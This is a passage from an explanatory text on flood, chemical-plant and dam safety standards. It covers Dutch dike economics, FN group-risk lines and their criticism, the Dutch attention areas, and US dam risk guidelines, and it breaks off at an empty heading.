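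Kind's colleagues also varied all the uncertain inputs together in 10,000 random draws. Where the best estimate was 1 in 2,000, the 80 percent range ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is wider than a legal class. Most of the uncertainty came from estimating the damage a flood would do in 2050.

One answer from defenders of the method is that, although the range is wide for any one area, the ranking of the areas stays much the same, and a government can use the ranking to decide where to spend first. Eijgenraam checked the ranking against a non-monetary measure, the number of inhabitants per kilometre of dike. For 20 areas along the Rhine, this measure matched the calculated optimum well. The match is good evidence for the ranking, but it cannot show whether the standards as a whole are too strict or too loose.

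Errors also affect the height of the dike less than they affect the number in the law. With B at 0.33 metres, 23 centimetres of extra height halves the flood probability. In the Alblasserwaard, a low-lying area east of Rotterdam, Eijgenraam found that 50 percent more damage would raise the first reinforcement only from 61 to 67 centimetres. If the water there rose much more slowly than expected, 46 centimetres would have been enough, but the unnecessary 15 centimetres would add only 6 percent to the total cost of floods and dikes. He therefore advised governments to err on the side of safety.

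A regulator could still end up changing the law with every new estimate. In March 2024 the Expertise Network (ENW in Dutch) advised the ministry on how to weigh changes in the discount rate, according to its *Terugblik 2024*. The full advice, *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen*, recommends restraint in changing the standards, because they have to last for decades while the inputs change regularly, and because the calculations were only meant to advise the politicians who decide.

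### Who bears the remaining risk

In a calculation of expected damage, a loss of €100,000 for one household equals a loss of €1 for each of 100,000 households. A household that loses €100,000 suffers far more than one that loses €1, so the calculation needs an assumption about who pays after a flood.

Kind assumed that a flood would cost a household half its consumption and that the government would compensate three quarters of the loss, leaving the household to lose an eighth of its consumption. With the degree of risk aversion he chose, a household that stands to lose a share x of its consumption counts the loss as ((1 − x)^−3 − 1) / 3 instead of x. For an eighth, that is 0.164 instead of 0.125. The difference, 0.039, is 8 percent of the original loss of one half, so Kind added a risk premium of 8 percent to the material damage. If the government paid only half, the premium would rise to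 41 percent. If it paid nothing, the same formula gives a premium of about 370 percent, which would make material damage count almost five times.

No Dutch law obliges the government to pay a fixed share of flood damage. The three-quarters figure is based on smaller disasters, because the country has had no great flood since 1953. In the original study, Kind therefore called on the government to accept responsibility for compensation if it based policy on the results. Without that commitment, residents bear a risk that the calculation assigns to taxpayers.

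They also carry the risk while a dike is below standard. Jonkman and colleagues wrote that nobody could successfully sue the central government if a lack of money kept it from meeting a flood standard. They still thought the legal standards were effective, because a failure to meet them is almost impossible to overlook.

Eijgenraam and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves a massive trade-off between efficiency and equity. Some critics wanted to base the standards mainly on the risk of death. Eijgenraam and colleagues replied that the economic results are much more robust than the casualty figures, and that no other method shows openly what the country gets for its money. The floor partly addresses the critics' concern by guaranteeing a minimum level of protection, but above that level people behind expensive dikes still get less protection than people behind cheap ones.

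### Losses that a country cannot recover from

Van Dantzig's formula assumes that people rebuild after a flood. The term P × S / r adds up the expected damage of every future year, as if the polder were always there to flood again. Van Dantzig saw that a flood could be so severe that reclaiming the land became practically impossible, and the value of the land and buildings would then be the wrong measure of the loss.

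A permanent loss includes everything the area would have produced later. If a polder produces €1 billion a year, losing it permanently costs €25 billion at a discount rate of 4 percent. If its output would have grown by 2 percent a year, the loss is €50 billion, and with growth of 3.8 percent it is €500 billion. If growth equals the discount rate, the loss is infinite. The formula then gives an optimal flood probability of zero, which no dike can achieve.

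A flood that covers more land also leaves a country with fewer resources to house people, feed them and rebuild. Van Dantzig expected the loss to jump once those resources were no longer enough, and to level off only when the nation could no longer exist. He could not estimate the probability of a flood that large or the loss it would cause. He also questioned whether an average was a suitable guide when a society faces too few comparable risks for good and bad luck to even out.

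One possible fix is to give large losses extra weight. Eijgenraam notes that an analyst can multiply the damage by a factor or raise it to a power greater than one, although he did neither in his own calculations. A factor of ten would add about 76 centimetres to the dike in the first example, which is affordable. But the method gives no basis for choosing between a factor of ten and a factor of a thousand, and no factor is large enough for an unlimited loss.

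The defenders' best reply is that Dutch floods are not of this kind. The 1953 flood cost about 10 percent of GDP, and workers closed the breaches before the next winter. Eijgenraam and colleagues treated each of the country's many dike rings separately because they found that a flood in one hardly affects the probability of a flood in another. Jonkman and colleagues were less confident. They warned that one storm could again flood several rings at once, as in 1953, when the sea broke through in about 140 places in roughly ten of the present rings. Standards that are economically optimal for each ring could therefore still leave the country exposed to a combined loss that nobody included in the calculation.

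## Limiting accidents with many deaths: chemical plant siting

For chemical plants, as for dikes, a limit on individual risk does not stop a single accident from killing many people. Suppose a tank of toxic gas has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bursting each year, and the gas would kill everyone in a tenth of the surrounding neighbourhood, with the wind direction determining which tenth. Each resident then has an individual risk of 1 in a million a year, which Dutch law allows for homes near a chemical plant. But if 10,000 people live in the neighbourhood, a burst tank would kill about 1,000 of them.

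Dutch policy long had a separate yardstick for such accidents, based on group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the yardstick was a chance of 1 in a billion a year. The risk from the tank in the example is 10,000 times that.

### A binding limit and a guide value

The EU's Seveso directives, named after an Italian town near a 1976 chemical accident, require member states to keep hazardous plants at an appropriate distance from homes and public places. Each country chooses its own method. The Netherlands chose calculated risk, and a 2004 decree limited the individual risk of death at homes, schools, hospitals and large shops to 1 in a million a year. For scattered houses and small businesses, the same number was a target that authorities could exceed under certain conditions. Existing plants had until 2010 to meet the limit, according to the Danish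 Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a 2009 comparison of national rules.

The calculation assumes a person stands outdoors at the same spot all year, so evacuation does not lower the result, whereas for floods it does. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text, estimates that a lifetime of exposure at the limit shortens life expectancy by about one day.

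For group risk the Dutch used a line on the FN graph:

F = 10^-3 / N²

The line applies to each plant separately. The table's last column shows a different line that starts at the same value for 10 deaths but becomes stricter only in proportion to the death toll.

| Deaths | Dutch guide value per year | One accident in | Proportional line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10^-5 | 100,000 years | 10^-5 |
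| 100 or more | 10^-7 | 10 million years | 10^-6 |
| 1,000 or more | 10^-9 | 1 billion years | 10^-7 |

On logarithmic axes, the proportional line has a slope of one. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is constant along this line. The Dutch line has a slope of two, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line is a hundred times stricter than the proportional line.

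The line began as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The government later applied it to every plant under the Seveso directives, although Jonkman and colleagues note that the cost of reducing risk differs considerably between types of plant. The official reason for the slope was that the public is especially averse to accidents with many deaths. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency adds that a large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, which lowers the victims' chances of survival, and can kill so many people in one neighbourhood that the community cannot cope. But nobody can quantify these effects, so the agency found no specific argument for a slope of exactly two. It thought a slope of one would be defensible up to about five deaths, and a slope steeper than two above 500 to 1,000.

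Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses the same slope as the Dutch line but allows ten times the frequency. Its limit is binding, whereas the Dutch line was only a guide value. Dutch authorities could approve a plan that exceeded it if they gave proper reasons, and court rulings gradually settled what counted as proper.

The *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023) from RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, explains how this duty worked for building within 200 metres of routes that carry dangerous goods. The authority had to justify the group risk if it was above the guide value, or if it was above a tenth of the guide value and the plan raised it by more than 10 percent. Twelve successive plans that each raised the group risk by 9 percent would therefore nearly triple it without triggering the duty, provided it stayed below the guide value.

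A binding line avoids this gradual growth but makes planning harder. In *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), who work for the Flemish government, compare the line to a bucket that each new development fills a little further. They point out that the distance between a tank and a school is the same whichever came first, but group risk depends on everyone who lives nearby. Early developments use up the room under the line, and the authority must refuse any plan that would cross it, however useful. Developers may therefore rush to build before the bucket is full.

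### Britain, Germany and France

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed treating an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch guide value for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter. But the two numbers have different functions, since the British one is an upper limit and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) still applies below it. The British limit is also a single point, so it sets no separate limit for an accident with 500 deaths.

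HSE used individual risk and the number of people exposed to judge plans for land near a plant. At the time of the Danish comparison, it advised against new housing if more than 25 people would face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year, or if more than 75 would face a risk above 1 in a million a year. These limits take some account of group risk without an FN curve, but HSE judges each plan separately, so the total group risk can still grow. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix report that HSE accepts this deliberately.

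Germany does not calculate frequencies. If planners know little about a future plant, guidelines from 2005 recommend a distance of 200, 500, 900 or 1,500 metres, depending on the substance. The distance is 200 metres for ethylene oxide and 1,500 metres for chlorine. An expert commission calculated the distances by assuming a standard accident, usually a leak in average weather through a hole the size of a broken 25-millimetre pipe. For toxic gases, the distance ends where nearly everyone could breathe the air for an hour without permanent injury.

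An inspector can check such a rule with a map, but the choice of hole size depends on an unstated judgment about probability. The German method leaves out the collapse of a whole tank and fires that make several tanks fail at once. According to the Danish agency, a regulator who considers only representative accidents in effect denies that larger ones can happen.

The agency also showed how to connect a fixed distance to a risk target. Suppose the distance equals the reach of an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. An accident usually affects only a tenth or a hundredth of the area within its reach, because the wind blows one way at a time. Someone at the edge therefore has a risk of about 1 in a million a year or less, which meets the usual limit for homes. The calculation covers only individual risk, so an authority still has to assess separately larger accidents that could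 reach a crowded district beyond that distance.

France also worked mainly with reference accidents until 21 September 2001, when the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse exploded. Between 1675 and the First World War, the works had moved four times to stay clear of the growing city. After that, the factories stayed where they were while the city expanded toward them. The population of Toulouse grew fivefold and that of the wider urban area tenfold. Local authorities knew about the conflict but found it hard to resolve.

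After the explosion, France brought probability into its rules but did not require a full calculation. An analyst puts each accident into one of five frequency classes, with ten accidents in one class counting as one in the next class up. The analyst then maps how far each accident's effects reach. Each point's zone depends on the worst effect there and the combined frequency of the accidents that cause it. The authorities forbid most new building in the more dangerous zones and can buy out residents in the worst two. In the milder zones they can require measures such as stronger windows, which as a rule of thumb should cost no more than a tenth of the property's value. Unlike the British and German rules, the French rules also cover existing homes.

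France uses a second table in place of an FN line. The table compares the frequency class of an accident with the number of people exposed, and its steps are about as steep as the Dutch line. In the highest exposure class, for example when more than ten people are in the zone of very serious effects, the table rules out approval at any frequency. A French plant owner therefore cannot win approval by arguing that the accident is extremely unlikely, as a Dutch or Flemish owner could in principle.

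### The chemical line applied to floods

Applied to a flood with 10,000 deaths, the Dutch line for chemical plants would allow a frequency of at most 10^-3 / 10,000² = 10^-11 a year, or one flood in 100 billion years. The strictest Dutch flood standard, 1 in 100,000 a year, allows a frequency a million times higher.

No dike can meet such a requirement. With the numbers van Dantzig used for Hook of Holland, raising the dike by only about 5.3 metres would reduce the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 10^-11. But this calculation extrapolates from about a century of measurements to billions of years, and it covers only high water, not piping or a lock that fails to close.

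Jonkman and colleagues estimated how far the existing dikes were from the chemical line. For each dike ring they used the expected number of deaths and the flood probability, which they calculated as if the dikes met the standards of the time. They assumed that higher death tolls become exponentially less likely, which matched the three areas with detailed calculations fairly well. They then drew the lowest line of the form F = C/N² that stayed above the resulting FN curve. C measures the group risk, and the chemical guide value corresponds to C = 0.001.

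| Dike ring | Flood probability per year | Expected deaths in a flood | C | Times above the chemical line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | 150 | 150,000 |
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | 103 | 103,000 |
| Island of Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | 39 | 39,000 |

To meet the chemical guide value, South Holland would need a flood probability of about 1 in a billion a year. IJsselmonde has half the flood probability of Dordrecht but almost four times its C, because the formula squares the number of deaths. The choice of slope matters less for finding the worst places, since the same eight dike rings ranked highest with a slope of one, in a somewhat different order.

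The researchers used C to compare dike rings and did not propose the chemical line as a standard. They described three ways the government could use group risk: as background for policy, as a guide value that it could exceed for good reasons, or as a legal limit. In the end, the government considered group risk for only six segments.

Dutch authorities had a similar experience with Schiphol airport, whose risk to people on the ground greatly exceeded the guide value for industry. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix conclude that the guide value did not apply to airports, rather than that the airport was unacceptable. They think a limit on group risk reflects what society gets in return for the risk, which differs between industries. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) likewise argues that a government cannot judge risks separately from benefits, and that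 different kinds of risk need different approaches.

The argument is reasonable, but supporters of any valued activity that fails a test can use it to call the test inapplicable. For large strategic decisions, the Health Council recommended a procedure in which everyone involved states what the activity contributes to the public interest, whether this outweighs the risk, and who bears the risk. A regulator who borrows an FN line from another field would have to do the same, and find out what it costs to reduce the risk in the new field.

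Regulators can sometimes use similar numbers for different hazards. Hong Kong has nearly the same group risk criteria for landslides and hazardous plants. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix attribute this to its planning system, in which an application for a new plant must include a study of present and future development around the site. The authorities can then rezone land to keep the nearby population low enough to meet the criteria. The Dutch can do little rezoning of this kind in South Holland, because people already live behind the dikes.

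### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to FN limit lines in any field, arguing that they can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions.

The first problem is that the verdict depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose the limit is F = 1/N. A system whose accidents each kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.11 a year, fails because the limit for 10 deaths is 0.1. Its expected toll is 1.1 deaths a year. Another system has accidents that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, at frequencies of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001 a year. It passes because its curve touches the line at all three points without crossing it, although its expected toll is higher, at 2.8 deaths a year.

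The inconsistency appears when a regulator judges two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the same limit:

1. System A kills 10 people in each accident and has 0.1 accidents a year. System B kills 100 and has 0.01 accidents a year. Both are exactly at the limit.
2. For the two together, the limit should be the sum of the separate limits, 2/N. That allows 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, and 0.02 with 100 or more.
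3. The combined frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01. Together the systems reach only 55 percent of the limit, although nothing about them has changed.

Assessing the systems together can also change the result. If both had 80 percent more accidents, each would fail on its own, but together they would pass, with 0.198 accidents a year causing 10 or more deaths and 0.018 causing 100 or more. A company could get approval for two unacceptable plants by presenting them as one. With the Dutch line the gap is larger, and the frequencies could almost double before the pair failed.

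Regulators who limit group risk have to decide what counts as one system. The Dutch applied their guide value to each plant, but calculated group risk per kilometre for roads, railways and pipelines. Jonkman and colleagues considered cities, provinces, dike rings and the whole country as possible units for flood risk. A limit for each plant also does not limit the total risk, because the number of plants can grow.

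Evans and Verlander propose that regulators instead minimize expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. A regulator who considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each can give it extra weight before calculating the average. The averages for separate systems can be added together, so two systems that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together.

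Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to derive FN lines from expected utility theory, but they reply that the lines have proved practical tools in Dutch policy on hazardous plants. That is a fair defence of the Dutch guide value, which obliged an authority to explain itself but left the decision open. It works less well for Flanders, where the line determines whether a plant is acceptable.

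The proposed alternative is also incomplete because, like the cost-benefit calculation for dikes, it does not determine how much extra weight a large accident should get. A regulator who keeps an FN line can at least reduce the inconsistency by defining in advance what counts as one system, so that owners cannot split or merge their sites to get a better result.

### A partial return to zones

The Dutch government moved away from the FN line because a review of its policy had found that the concept of group risk and the FN curve did not fit the way administrators and citizens think about danger, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials from the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. Planners also used the curve too late, to test finished plans, when it was hard to move a building or add protection.

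The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, therefore introduced "attention areas", where an accident could kill people indoors unless someone takes extra measures. IPLO's *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, an official explanation, describes them as three shells around the source of danger.

| Attention area | What determines its edge at a plant | Fixed distance along transport routes |
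|---|---|---|
| Fire | Heat radiation of 10 kilowatts per square metre | 30 m |
| Explosion | A pressure wave of 10 kilopascals, or heat radiation of 35 kilowatts per square metre from a burst tank of liquefied gas | 200 m |
| Toxic cloud | People indoors could die after at most 30 minutes of exposure; for planning, no further than 1,500 m | 300 m |

A municipality that allows a new hospital, primary school or similar building in a fire or explosion area must apply extra building rules. For other new buildings the rules are optional, and there are no new requirements for existing buildings. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but they no longer have to compare an FN curve with a guide value. The individual risk limit of 1 in a million still applies.

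Probability still plays a part in setting the areas. The 2020 guide set the edge at the furthest distance at which any accident with a frequency above 1 in a billion a year could kill, and noted that officials were still discussing a cut-off of 1 in 100 million. Above the cut-off, frequency makes no difference, so an accident expected once in 10,000 years produces the same area as an equally large one expected once in 10 million years.

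This became the main point of dispute. A group of companies, local authorities and ministries proposed that the areas should extend only to the line where individual risk falls below 1 in 100 million a year. The state secretary, a junior minister, refused, explaining why in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023). At roughly one company in three, that line lies within the site or only just outside it, so the municipality would have had nothing to consider, even though an accident could reach much further. The state secretary argued that a municipality needs to know everywhere people indoors might lack protection, even if the chance is small, because a simple change of layout can sometimes make the whole area safer.

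The government limited the toxic cloud areas used for planning to 1,500 metres, on the grounds that a municipality can take useful measures only within a limited area. The public map still shows the full extent of these areas. Both decisions make sense for getting planners to think about protection, but less sense for deciding how much protection is enough, because a municipality that knows only the size of an area cannot tell whether the danger justifies the cost.

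Local officials noticed this problem. Almost a year after the Act took effect, they still had many questions about the areas, including how to tell whether measures suit the level of risk, so IPLO invited them to information sessions. The project applications that Omgevingsdienst NL (2026) published still included further work on a step-by-step method for weighing group risk within the areas.

The ministry commissioned an evaluation of how the reform came about, Arcadis' *Procesevaluatie Programma Modernisering Omgevingsveiligheid* (2025). Arcadis considered it too early to measure the reform's effects. Drawing on documents and 13 interviews, it found that the results were not yet visible in practice. The parties had worked towards shared goals until the areas became concrete, and then began to pursue their own interests. The programme had also meant to involve citizens but failed to.

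The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) summarizes an RIVM study of people living near hazardous sites. Residents appreciated being able to see the areas on a public map and sensed that the danger was greater inside them, but they disagreed on what an area meant. They trusted the government to keep them safe, so the map did not alarm them much. The areas are thus easier to grasp than an FN curve, but the study does not show that they understand how large the risk is.

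An independent committee will finish evaluating the whole Act in 2029, according to a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. Counting accidents will not help the committee much. The ministry partly credits the older risk-based policy with keeping the number of major accidents low, but the Netherlands has only about 400 companies under the Seveso directives. If every company were exactly at the old guide value, an accident with ten or more deaths would happen about once in 250 years. Even at ten times that risk, the country would have a 45 percent chance of going twenty years without one.

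Koopmans (2026), in *Beoordeling Periodieke rapportage XII Artikel 22 Omgevingsveiligheid en Milieurisico's*, found that most evaluations in this field scored only 2 out of 5 for the strength of their evidence. He argues that researchers could test the effect of standards properly, for example with a control group. For the attention areas, that would mean comparing what municipalities build inside and just outside the boundaries, and how well those buildings protect their occupants.

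## Judging existing structures: dam safety

A planner can refuse permission for a new house beside a chemical plant, but a dam built decades ago already has people living below it. Its owner can repair it, lower the reservoir or accept the risk. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that supplies water in the western United States, owns 360 storage dams and dikes whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. It cannot rebuild them all at once, so it must choose which to repair first. Large dam owners in the United States and Australia now use fixed engineering standards and risk targets side by side.

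### The largest flood and the strongest earthquake

The traditional standard applies to high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill someone. Such a dam must safely pass the probable maximum flood, the largest flood that hydrologists think the local weather and terrain could reasonably produce. It must also hold back its reservoir after the maximum credible earthquake, the strongest that nearby faults could cause. Engineers use prescribed calculations to check whether a dam meets both requirements.

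Both tests concern extreme loads, but a dam can also fail without one through internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil away. The piping that threatens Dutch dikes is one form of it. Internal erosion destroyed Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describe how the builders had dug trenches into fractured rock and filled them with soil that water could easily wash away. The trenches looked like a familiar design feature, so nobody immediately saw the danger.

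A dam can comply with engineering manuals, which include rules for seepage, and still fail. Snorteland, Vroman and Arcement (2020) work for the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which owns and repairs dams and levees across the country. Their paper, *Experience Using Risk-Informed Design Standards*, lists several American failures, including Teton and the New Orleans levees, and states that many of the structures would have met existing standards.

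The traditional standard also does little to help an owner set priorities. According to FERC, the US energy regulator, agencies in the late 1970s treated a dam that might kill a few people the same as one that might kill several thousand. If thirty of an owner's dams cannot pass the probable maximum flood, all thirty fail the standard, whether they stand above a farm or a city.

### Two numbers for each dam

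The Bureau of Reclamation compares each facility with two main values: a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and an annualized life loss of 0.001. Its engineers estimate the risk in four steps:

1. They list the specific ways in which the dam could fail.
2. They break each one down into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply.
3. They estimate the deaths, mainly from the severity of the flood and the warning time. The death rates come from about 60 past cases.
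4. They add up the failure probabilities, and the annualized life losses, of all the ways of failing.

Suppose a dam above a valley town can fail only by internal erosion. The reservoir reaches the critical level every year. The chance that erosion then starts is 1 in 100, the chance that no layer of the dam filters out the moving soil is 1 in 10, and the chance that the crew fails to stop the leak in time is 1 in 50. Multiplying these chances gives a failure probability of 1 in 50,000 a year, one-fifth of the first value of 1 in 10,000. But if the flood would kill 200 people, the annualized life loss is 200 / 50,000 = 0.004, four times the second value of 0.001. The owner could meet the second value by cutting the failure probability to 1 in 200,000 a year, or by improving the warning system enough to reduce the expected deaths to 50.

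The table compares this dam with three other invented ones.

| Dam | Yearly failure probability | Deaths | Annualized life loss | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a single farm | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | Fails | Passes |
| Above a valley town | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 0.004 | Passes | Fails |
| Above a village | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 0.00025 | Passes | Passes |
| Above a city | 1 in 2 million | 5,000 | 0.0025 | Passes | Fails |

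The first value protects people in thinly populated places, such as the family on the farm, as the Dutch floor on individual risk does.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from Britain. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual it shares with USACE, traces it to HSE's regulation of the oil and gas industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Dam organizations in Canada and Australia also use it. The 2022 guidelines defend it by comparison with everyday risk. The average American had about a 0.9 percent chance of dying from any cause in 2019, roughly 90 times the risk from a dam that just meets the figure. But that average includes the elderly, and for a child, whose other risks are far smaller, the dam would be a much larger part of the total.

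Under the second value, the tolerable failure probability falls as the death toll rises, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths to 1 in a million a year for 1,000 deaths. The old Dutch guide value for chemical plants was a thousand times stricter at 1,000 deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation considers the exact rate of this decrease less important than the principle that dams which could kill many people should meet a higher standard.

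Both values apply to each facility separately. If all 360 dams and dikes were separate facilities, each with an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000, one would fail about every 28 years on average.

### What happens above and below the values

The case for action is stronger when the estimated risk is above either value, and it grows as the risk rises further. If the engineers are confident in the estimate, they look for ways to reduce the risk, such as adding a filter against internal erosion or rebuilding a spillway. If new information could easily move the estimate to the other side of that value, they usually investigate first, for example by drilling into the foundation or updating the flood study.

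The bureau also gives each facility a priority rating from 1 to 5. A dam rated 1 typically shows direct evidence of a problem that could make it fail, and the bureau must act immediately. A dam rated 5 needs only routine monitoring. Because different teams' numerical estimates are not fully consistent, the engineers do not base the rating on them alone. They also consider the condition of the dam and whether the danger arises in normal operation or only in a rare flood.

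Repairs can take years, so the bureau may first restrict the reservoir level, monitor the dam more closely or store emergency materials beside it. As a rule of thumb, a finished repair should bring the risk to a tenth of the guideline value or less. But if the last tenfold reduction would more than double the cost, the bureau may accept a smaller reduction and spend the money on another dam.

The case for action weakens when a dam is below both values, although monitoring continues. The bureau makes an exception to the life-loss value for dams with a failure probability below 1 in a million, such as the one above the city. Without this exception, those dams would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to improve.

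USACE manages its dams in a similar way. *Safety of Dams* (USACE, 2014), its main dam safety regulation, describes three queues: dams that need further study, dams that need a repair plan, and dams with approved repairs that await funding. A dam's place in a queue depends largely on urgency, but a lower-risk dam can move ahead if repairing it would reduce the total risk of all the dams faster. A dam in the most urgent class usually waits behind less urgent ones if its failure would not endanger lives.

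### New dams and very rare disasters

USACE and FERC use the same two values as the Bureau of Reclamation. They also limit individual risk and compare each dam's FN curve with a limit line. The Bureau does not draw FN curves, because it thinks they add no useful information.

The two agencies apply the same limits to new dams as to existing ones, but they expect new dams to pose less risk because designers can use current methods from the start. The Bureau of Reclamation wants new dams to be "comfortably below" its values but gives no separate limits for them. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a voluntary association whose guidelines the American agencies drew on, set stricter limits for new dams. Its 2003 guidelines allowed the most exposed person a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from an existing dam but only 1 in 100,000 from a new one. The difference makes economic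 sense because putting a filter into a dam during construction costs less than digging one in later, but it means that the protection people downstream get depends on the dam's age.

The agencies also disagree about disasters that are very unlikely but would kill thousands. ANCOLD's 2003 limit for existing dams stopped getting stricter beyond 100 deaths. USACE and FERC instead require a special review if a failure could kill 1,000 or more people and has a probability below 1 in a million a year. The reviewers weigh the dam's benefits, check that it follows current engineering practice and scrutinize the estimate. USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) explains that the methods for estimating such small probabilities have limitations.

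USACE or FERC would therefore give the dam above the city a special review. At the Bureau of Reclamation, the dam would fall below the cut-off, although the bureau expects its engineers to look harder for practical improvements as the possible death toll rises. The special review seems better, because an error in the estimate matters most at a dam like this one, and a cut-off at 1 in a million relies on the estimate where it is hardest to check.

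### Arguing that a risk is low enough

A dam that meets the limits must still satisfy ALARP, the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. To argue that it does, owners rely largely on the cost per life saved, which is the yearly cost of a measure divided by the reduction in annualized life loss.

Suppose the owner of the dam above the valley town has cut the dam's failure probability to 1 in 200,000, so the annualized life loss is exactly 0.001. A further measure costing $450,000 a year would cut the probability to 1 in 2 million. It would save 0.0009 lives a year, at a cost of $500 million per life saved. FERC reproduces a scale from ANCOLD that compares the cost per life saved with the value of a statistical life, taken to be about $10 million.

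| Case for the measure | Cost per life just below the limit | Cost per life at a hundredth of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 to 10 times the value of a life | 1 to 3 times |
| Poor | 10 times or more | 3 times or more |

The measure's cost per life saved is 50 times the value of a life, so the case for it is poor, and the owner could argue that the risk is already low enough. The case would become moderate if the measure cost less than $90,000 a year. Analysts may first subtract the avoided property damage from the measure's cost, which lowers the cost per life saved.

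Reducing the dam's risk from 0.004 to the limit of 0.001 would save 0.003 lives a year, worth $30,000 a year at $10 million per life. That benefit alone would justify few major repairs. But above the limit, FERC wants owners to reduce the risk regardless of cost, unless the dam brings society some extraordinary benefit. At a dam like this one, the limit would therefore justify the expensive repair, and ALARP would add only cheap measures.

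FERC does not prescribe a ratio, and the owner must consider good engineering practice and the community's concerns as well as the cost per life. If those concerns are serious, for example because a nursing home stands just below the dam or an earlier incident has destroyed trust, the risk would normally have to be no more than a hundredth of the limit. The owner's ability to pay does not count, although FERC may allow more time.

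The Bureau of Reclamation takes a looser approach. It calls ALARP an "opportunity" to do more once the main decision is made, and gives "low-hanging fruit" as an example of a practicable action. It notes that American law has not settled how ALARP relates to claims against the federal government. The Bureau's engineers have to show that a further measure is worthwhile, whereas in Britain the employer has to show that it is not worth requiring.

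### Guidelines instead of binding limits

None of these agencies declares a dam safe or unsafe because of a risk estimate. FERC calls the estimates "little more than index values" that are useful for comparing dams if everyone calculates them the same way. The Bureau of Reclamation considers estimates slightly above and slightly below the threshold often indistinguishable, and thinks an error of a factor of two or three should rarely change a decision.

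The engineers therefore write a "dam safety case", a reasoned argument for or against action. In it they must reconcile the risk estimate with the dam's design, construction, condition and behaviour, and state how likely new information is to change the result. A good case can justify leaving a dam alone when its risk is above the threshold, or working on a dam when its risk is below it. At the Bureau of Reclamation, the engineers must argue for one recommendation rather than lay out the options, and senior officials then decide whether to accept it.

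This flexibility suits an agency that owns its dams and mainly wants to spend its budget well. It is more awkward for FERC, which regulates dams that belong to others, because an owner who disagrees can point out that the number was never a strict criterion. FERC therefore makes the owner document every argument and judges each case on its merits, so enforcement depends on reviewers who can tell a good case from a weak one.

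Guidelines based on deaths can also miss expensive accidents. In February 2017 the spillway of Oroville Dam in California broke up. The dam held, but the authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation has since extended its analysis to incidents that are unlikely to kill anyone directly. It has set no numerical limit for these incidents, and its engineers compare them on a grid of probability and economic cost.

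### Did it change the repairs?

The clearest evidence comes from two projects that Snorteland and colleagues describe. The first is Moose Creek Dam, a 13-kilometre dam that protects Fairbanks, Alaska, and stands on deep, porous gravel. During moderate floods, water had repeatedly bubbled up behind it, carrying sand. To meet the standard for seepage, the designers planned an underground wall 6.5 metres deep. A closer look at how the dam could fail showed that only a thin layer of sand and silt directly under it was likely to erode. Four of the five sections therefore got a 3.5-metre wall and the fifth a 5-metre wall, which saved about $80 million. The dam does not meet the required safety factor, but USACE judged the risk tolerable.

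The second project concerns the levees along the Trinity River in Dallas. They too failed a requirement in the design manual, and fixing the whole system would have cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. The requirement was based on floods like those on the Mississippi, which can last for months and soak a levee through. Even extreme floods on the Trinity last no more than two weeks, which is too short to saturate the heavy clay. After almost a thousand calculations of seepage and stability, USACE and the city concluded that the risk was tolerable. Rain may still cause shallow slides, which the city can repair.

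Both cases show that risk analysis changed what USACE built or decided not to build. They provide less evidence about whether the most dangerous dams now get repaired first. Testing that would require comparing the repairs an agency made with those it would have made under the old standard. The agency's own engineers also chose these cases to illustrate the method. Snorteland and colleagues add that risk analysis led to larger and more expensive designs in other projects, but they give no details.

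### Can risk analysis excuse a weak dam?

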